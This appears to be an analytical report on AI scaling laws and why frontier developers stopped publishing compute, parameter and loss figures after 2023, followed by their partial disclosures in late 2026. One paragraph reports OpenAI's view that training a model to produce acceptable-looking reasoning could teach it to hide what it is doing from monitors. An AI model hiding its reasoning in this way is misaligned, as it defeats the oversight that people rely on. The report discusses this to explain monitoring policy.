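*Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, relies much more on scaling laws. It says that several of the company's founders worked on the first scaling laws at OpenAI, and that these results helped justify training GPT-3. Anthropic attributed the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mostly to a 250-fold increase in compute, and guessed that the best models of 2023 used 50 times as much compute as GPT-3. It expected the compute used in the largest training runs to grow about a thousandfold over the next five years. If the scaling laws held, that would produce a much larger jump in ability than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and perhaps lead to the automation of most knowledge work before long.

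Anthropic also said that in 2019 its founders thought logical reasoning or handling images might be obstacles that would stop progress, and that models had since overcome several such obstacles. This is a reason to distrust predictions that an obstacle will stop progress, but it doesn't show that more compute will overcome the next one.

The argument goes from link 1 to link 4 without a measurement in between. The claim that a thousandfold increase in compute will produce a jump in ability at least as large as earlier ones is based on an analogy with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

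Anthropic's later models offer a way to check its forecast. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a factor of 50 puts the best models of early 2023 at about 1.6 × 10^25. A thousandfold increase over five years means quadrupling every year, or growing more than a hundredfold by late 2026. But according to Anthropic's chief architect, most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is about six times the 2023 figure. The forecast was about the largest runs anywhere, and some of those may have been much bigger, but Anthropic has still produced several frontier models with a small fraction of the compute it forecast.

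*Core Views* was more accurate in its conclusion than in its reasoning. The large jump in ability arrived, and faster than many people expected, but better algorithms and reinforcement learning seem to have contributed more to it than the thousandfold increase in compute would imply.

### The sceptics, and the reply that each model is a test

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against such arguments in *AI scaling myths* (2024). They pointed out that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts text, while users care about its abilities, and that no law governs when new abilities appear. They also argued that developers were running short of good training text and that customers were pushing them towards smaller, cheaper models. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

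A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About three-quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The essay was right about what scaling laws measure, and the companies' own studies support it. Attempts to forecast individual benchmark scores have had mixed success, and nobody has published a forecast that uses a model's loss to predict how well it will do paid work. The essay's doubts about pretraining also seemed justified for a while, because the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but they seem weaker now that the same measure has fallen sharply in 2026. A shortage of text has evidently not stopped developers from making better base models, whether through new data, new methods or more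 compute.

The claim about "scaling alone" is harder to judge because no leading developer has relied on scaling alone. It is still defensible if taken literally, but anyone who took it to mean that AI would soon stall was wrong, as the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index shows. The survey's phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. By early 2025, it could have included reinforcement learning for reasoning, which turned out to have a lot of room to grow, but some respondents may have pictured only larger versions of GPT-4.

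A common reply to the sceptics is that argument can't settle how far scaling goes, and that building each larger model is the test. OpenAI's Mark Chen made a version of it when GPT-4.5 matched the company's private projection. The reply is correct for link 1, because the only way to find out whether a loss curve continues is to train a model further along it. A company that spends heavily on such a run risks being wrong.

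For the later links, though, a new model tests scaling only if someone has said beforehand what result would count as failure. GPT-4.5 met its projection, but o3, which has a worse base model, scored higher on Anthropic's index, so whether scaling passed depends on which measure you choose afterwards. Successes also count in favour of scaling immediately, while a company can respond to a disappointing result by trying again with the next model. Fable 5.2's result on the Remote Labor Index would be much stronger evidence for the scaling argument if Anthropic had published a prediction of it, based on the model's loss, before anyone ran the test.

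## Why frontier developers published less after 2023

In 2022, DeepMind researchers argued that language models were too large for the compute used to train them. They could list the parameters and training tokens of the largest models because the developers had published them. Outsiders can't make that list for the leading models of 2026 because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the numbers needed to fit a scaling law, though several of their competitors still do. Competition is the best-supported reason for this change, but it doesn't fully explain it.

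### What the leading developers stopped disclosing

The clearest break came with GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* leaves out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

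| Publication | Parameters | Training compute | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 paper, 2020 | Given for eight models | Given | Curves on a chart |
| Chinchilla paper, 2022 | Given | Given | Formula with its constants |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Withheld | Only as a fraction of GPT-4's | One chart, on private code |
| o1 announcement, 2024 | Not given | Chart axes without usable values | Not given |
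| GPT-4.5 system card, 2025 | Not given | Only "more than 10x" GPT-4's efficiency | Not given |

*Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports that developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fudan University's summary of the index adds that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code.

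*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The drop from 58 to 40 is weak evidence of how much companies changed, because the 2025 edition added 55 new questions, kept only 9 unchanged and scored some companies for the first time. Companies that prepare their own transparency report also tend to score higher, and six of the 13, including Anthropic, didn't prepare one.

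Comparisons on a single item are more reliable. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, 6 × 10^23 FLOP, for the 2024 index but not for the 2025 one. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes checks for test questions in the training text, and OpenAI left out BIG-bench after finding parts of it there. In 2025, none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap between test questions and training text for its flagship model.

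The index is most useful when you look at the categories separately. These are the percentages of questions that some of the companies answered well enough to earn a point:

| Company and model | Compute | Properties of the training data | Basic information about the model | Safety mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 80% |
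| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22% | 20% | 75% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 11% | 20% | 75% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44% | 20% | 75% | 20% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more about their safety mitigations than Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek did, but much less about what went into their models. Even DeepSeek answered only four of nine questions (44 percent), and it did not disclose how much compute its final training run used. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave that figure.

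Some developers kept publishing scaling research after 2023. DeepSeek published scaling laws in January 2024. Meta and Apple published methods for predicting benchmark scores, a team working mainly at Meta published its reinforcement-learning curves, and Xiaomi released the records of a large training run. Google DeepMind's researchers also kept publishing, although their 2026 study of reinforcement learning used small game-playing networks. Developers published less about the leading closed models, which people usually have in mind when they cite scaling laws as grounds for expecting transformative AI.

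### Outside estimates of compute

Researchers outside the companies have tried to fill the gap. Epoch AI lists 33 models, released or announced up to about mid-2025, that it thinks took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It grades its confidence in each entry:

| Developer | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 3 | 2 |
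| All others | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The nine high-precision estimates are for models from Meta, NVIDIA, xAI, Inflection and three Chinese developers. For most of these, Epoch AI could multiply the parameter count by the dataset size, or work from the hardware and training time.

Epoch AI had to estimate the compute of several closed models from their benchmark scores. It fitted S-shaped curves relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knew, then used the curves to find the compute that would match a closed model's scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

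An error of that size may be tolerable for deciding which models a law should cover. But these estimates can't be used to test link 2 of the chain (lower loss gives better benchmark scores), or any other claim that scale raises scores. Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is derived from the model's benchmark scores. Plotting those scores against that figure is therefore partly circular, and the points will tend to fall near a smooth curve whatever the true compute was.

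Better algorithms push compute estimates too high, because an efficient model looks like one that used more compute. This is partly why Epoch AI gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

Measuring algorithmic progress is harder still. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and the next one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient.

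However, some methods help more at larger scale, so part of that gain may come from the extra compute. To remove this effect, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. The difference matters for predicting what happens if AI speeds up research while compute stays almost fixed.

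Both calculations require the scaling curve for the 2025 methods, which only the company has. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold efficiency gains each year and has to guess how the companies arrived at them. He asks companies to publish the data.

### Competition and safety

The best evidence that competition matters comes from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. When the company stopped withholding its losses, he wrote that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". A loss record reveals much less than a recipe does, so if OpenAI saw a risk in releasing 13 numbers, it presumably saw a larger one in releasing model sizes and scaling curves.

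According to press reports in 2023, Google told its AI researchers to hold back papers until the work had gone into products. In 2025, the press reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Both accounts rely heavily on current and former staff. They are good evidence that Google tightened its publishing rules, but they don't show that the rules stopped any particular scaling study.

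Wan and colleagues think that developers may hide how much compute they use because they see it as a competitive advantage. They also note that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. But companies' scores vary so much that the team gives more weight to each company's own choice than to pressures they all share.

That variation is weak evidence against competition as the explanation, because the companies aren't all competing at the frontier. IBM told the index that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for hyperparameter searches. IBM isn't trying to build the most capable model, so a rival learns little of value from these figures. Meta and DeepSeek are harder to explain, since they have competed near the frontier. But both have released their models'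 parameters for anyone to download, so hiding the parameter counts would be pointless.

Safety is also a motive, at least at Anthropic. *Core Views on AI Safety*, its 2023 essay, relied on scaling laws to predict a large jump in ability. The essay also said that Anthropic generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. Anthropic's founders had helped write OpenAI's scaling papers, so this policy took some of the field's most experienced authors out of public scaling research. The policy also helps Anthropic commercially, and readers can't tell from the company's silence alone which reason mattered more.

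OpenAI has given mixed reasons for other kinds of secrecy, such as hiding o1-preview's written-out reasoning from users. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company says its main reason was to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, since training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning could teach it to hide what it is doing. The secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. This ranking is OpenAI's own, and both reasons supported the same decision.

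The safety argument for withholding information is strongest for training methods, which would help others build dangerous systems sooner. It is weaker for figures such as total training FLOP or final loss, which help outsiders follow progress but not reproduce it. OpenAI withheld both kinds of information in 2023. Competition explains that decision better than safety does, because a rival could use even the total FLOP to estimate how much it would have to spend to catch up.

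### Lawsuits and the move to reinforcement learning

Copyright suits give developers a good reason not to say where their training text came from, because listing their sources may give evidence to the people suing them. Wan and colleagues suggest that these suits are one cause of secrecy about data, and cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

The risk of copyright lawsuits explains why developers don't release or describe their datasets, which makes scaling studies harder to reproduce, but not why they withhold parameter counts, compute and loss. Researchers can fit a scaling law using the number of training tokens, without a list of sources, and an author can't tell from a count of 15 trillion tokens whether a particular book was included. Meta published the token count for Llama 3 while authors were suing it.

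Developers may also have published less because they had less to report about pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI made most of its gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 through post-training and reasoning models, and a research team that spends its time on reinforcement learning won't write many papers about pretraining.

The move to reinforcement learning came too late to be the main cause. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details in March 2023, a year and a half before it announced o1. The move also gave companies new scaling results to publish. In 2022, OpenAI had published a detailed study of how optimising a learned reward goes wrong, but for o1 it released two charts without usable compute values.

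### Orion and the question of bad news

Companies might also have published less because their results were disappointing. The best-known case is Orion, OpenAI's code name for a large model trained to follow GPT-4. In November 2024, press reports said Orion had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI published no paper on Orion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said GPT-4.5 was the model it had called Orion.

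The loss record from 2026 gives some independent evidence. GPT-4.5's loss on OpenAI's code was roughly 4 percent lower than GPT-4's, so the larger run did produce a better base model. OpenAI has never said how much compute it used, so it is unclear whether a drop of that size was disappointing.

OpenAI's 2020 compute law gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Under that law, three times the compute lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and thirty times lowers it by about 16 percent. Epoch AI's low-precision estimates put GPT-4.5 at about three times GPT-4's compute, which would make the result close to normal. If the true factor was nearer thirty, the run fell far short. (The 2020 law comes from web text, so it may not fit code.)

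OpenAI's Mark Chen said that GPT-4.5 matched the company's projection, which doesn't necessarily contradict the press reports. The model's loss could have been exactly what OpenAI expected even if its abilities disappointed users, because no scaling law relates loss to abilities closely enough to rule this out.

Reports of trouble continued after GPT-4.5. After Google released Gemini 3, The Information attributed that model's strength to improvements in pretraining, an area where it said OpenAI had recently struggled. OpenAI's own record of its losses later supported this account of its struggles. The loss had been almost flat for nearly three years, and OpenAI did not publish the record until November 2026, after the loss had fallen sharply.

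That sequence is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the flat stretch because it was bad news. Anthropic's loss kept falling, apart from a pause in the middle, and Anthropic kept that record private too. Google had a pretraining success with Gemini 3 but hasn't released a comparable loss record. If companies withheld only bad news, Anthropic and Google would have had good reason to publish. A general habit of secrecy explains all three cases, though bad news may have made secrecy easier for OpenAI to maintain.

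### How unpublished failures bias the record

Leaving out results distorts what outsiders can learn, whatever the motive. For example, the Allen Institute forecast eight benchmark scores for its 7-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 3.8 points. If the team had published only the four best forecasts, even accurately reported, readers would have seen an average error of just under 1 point and concluded that the method worked very well.

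Meta published a forecast for ARC Challenge and OpenAI published one for HumanEval, but readers can't work out either company's success rate because they don't know how many other forecasts it made.

If a large run's loss is higher than a scaling law predicted, the developer can reasonably look for a bug or a badly chosen learning rate, fix it and train again. But if the developer publishes only the repaired run, the law appears to have predicted the result at the first attempt. Readers then underestimate how often large runs go wrong, and they can't check whether the law itself was wrong in some of those cases.

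Small studies can't make up for frontier developers publishing less. Academic groups can repeat a billion-parameter run many times and report the failures, but if a scaling law broke down only at 10^26 FLOP, only the few companies that can afford such runs would see it, and those companies disclose the least. Public evidence for scaling laws is therefore scarcest at the sizes that matter most for forecasts of transformative AI.

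The bias can also work against scaling, because the public record lags behind the technology when companies withhold good results. Until November 2026, people who believed that pretraining had hit a wall could cite GPT-4.5 and press reports, but they couldn't see the losses that would have shown otherwise. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart as information from a closed lab that finally supported the view that pretraining was still improving.

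A company could correct much of this by giving an outsider its forecasts before each large training run, because a missing result would then be easy to notice. OpenAI's 2023 plan to register its predictions could have worked this way if it had involved anyone outside the company.

### The releases of late 2026

The leading companies began to disclose more in September 2026. Anthropic wrote that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs" and published three internal measurements: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It also said it planned to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

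In November, OpenAI released its models' losses. Pachocki wrote that the decision "took some consideration" and that the urgent need for shared safety measures across the industry outweighed the help to competitors. OpenAI had cited safety in 2023 as a reason to withhold information about GPT-4, but by 2026 it was citing safety as a reason to publish. It wants companies to agree on limits to how fast they advance, and they can't agree on a limit based on loss without knowing each other's losses.

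The two positions are compatible because a loss on private code helps outsiders judge how fast a company is moving without telling them how to build the model. Sharing such a number was just as safe in 2023, but the companies were now discussing joint limits. Altman called the release the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and connected it to the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to set safety standards.

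Anthropic published its own figures twelve days after OpenAI. Kaplan acknowledged that labs rarely share this kind of data and said he was "responding in kind". He was also under some public pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had remarked that OpenAI had now shared more than Anthropic, and Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures. Competition had given both companies a reason not to publish, but it also made withholding data more awkward for Anthropic once OpenAI had released its own.

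OpenAI and Anthropic each published these figures when they were useful to the company, though that does not make the figures wrong. OpenAI's chart supported its proposal for limits based on loss, and Anthropic's comparison with a capability index supported its objections to that proposal. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has also argued since June 2026 that laws should cover large developers from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP strengthens that case. The figures also showed that each company had an unreleased model with a lower loss than any model it sold.

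The reversal is also only partial. Neither company gave a fitted curve or the compute behind each model in its record, so outsiders still can't check these results the way Epoch AI checked the Chinchilla formula. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who analysed OpenAI's losses for METR, discuss what further data would help people interpret them.

Companies that publish voluntarily can also stop as soon as the results become embarrassing. The Next Web reports that Pachocki wants regulators to make companies publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. Under such a rule, companies would no longer decide when to publish, but the rule would cover scaling results only if regulators also asked for the compute used and the failed forecasts.
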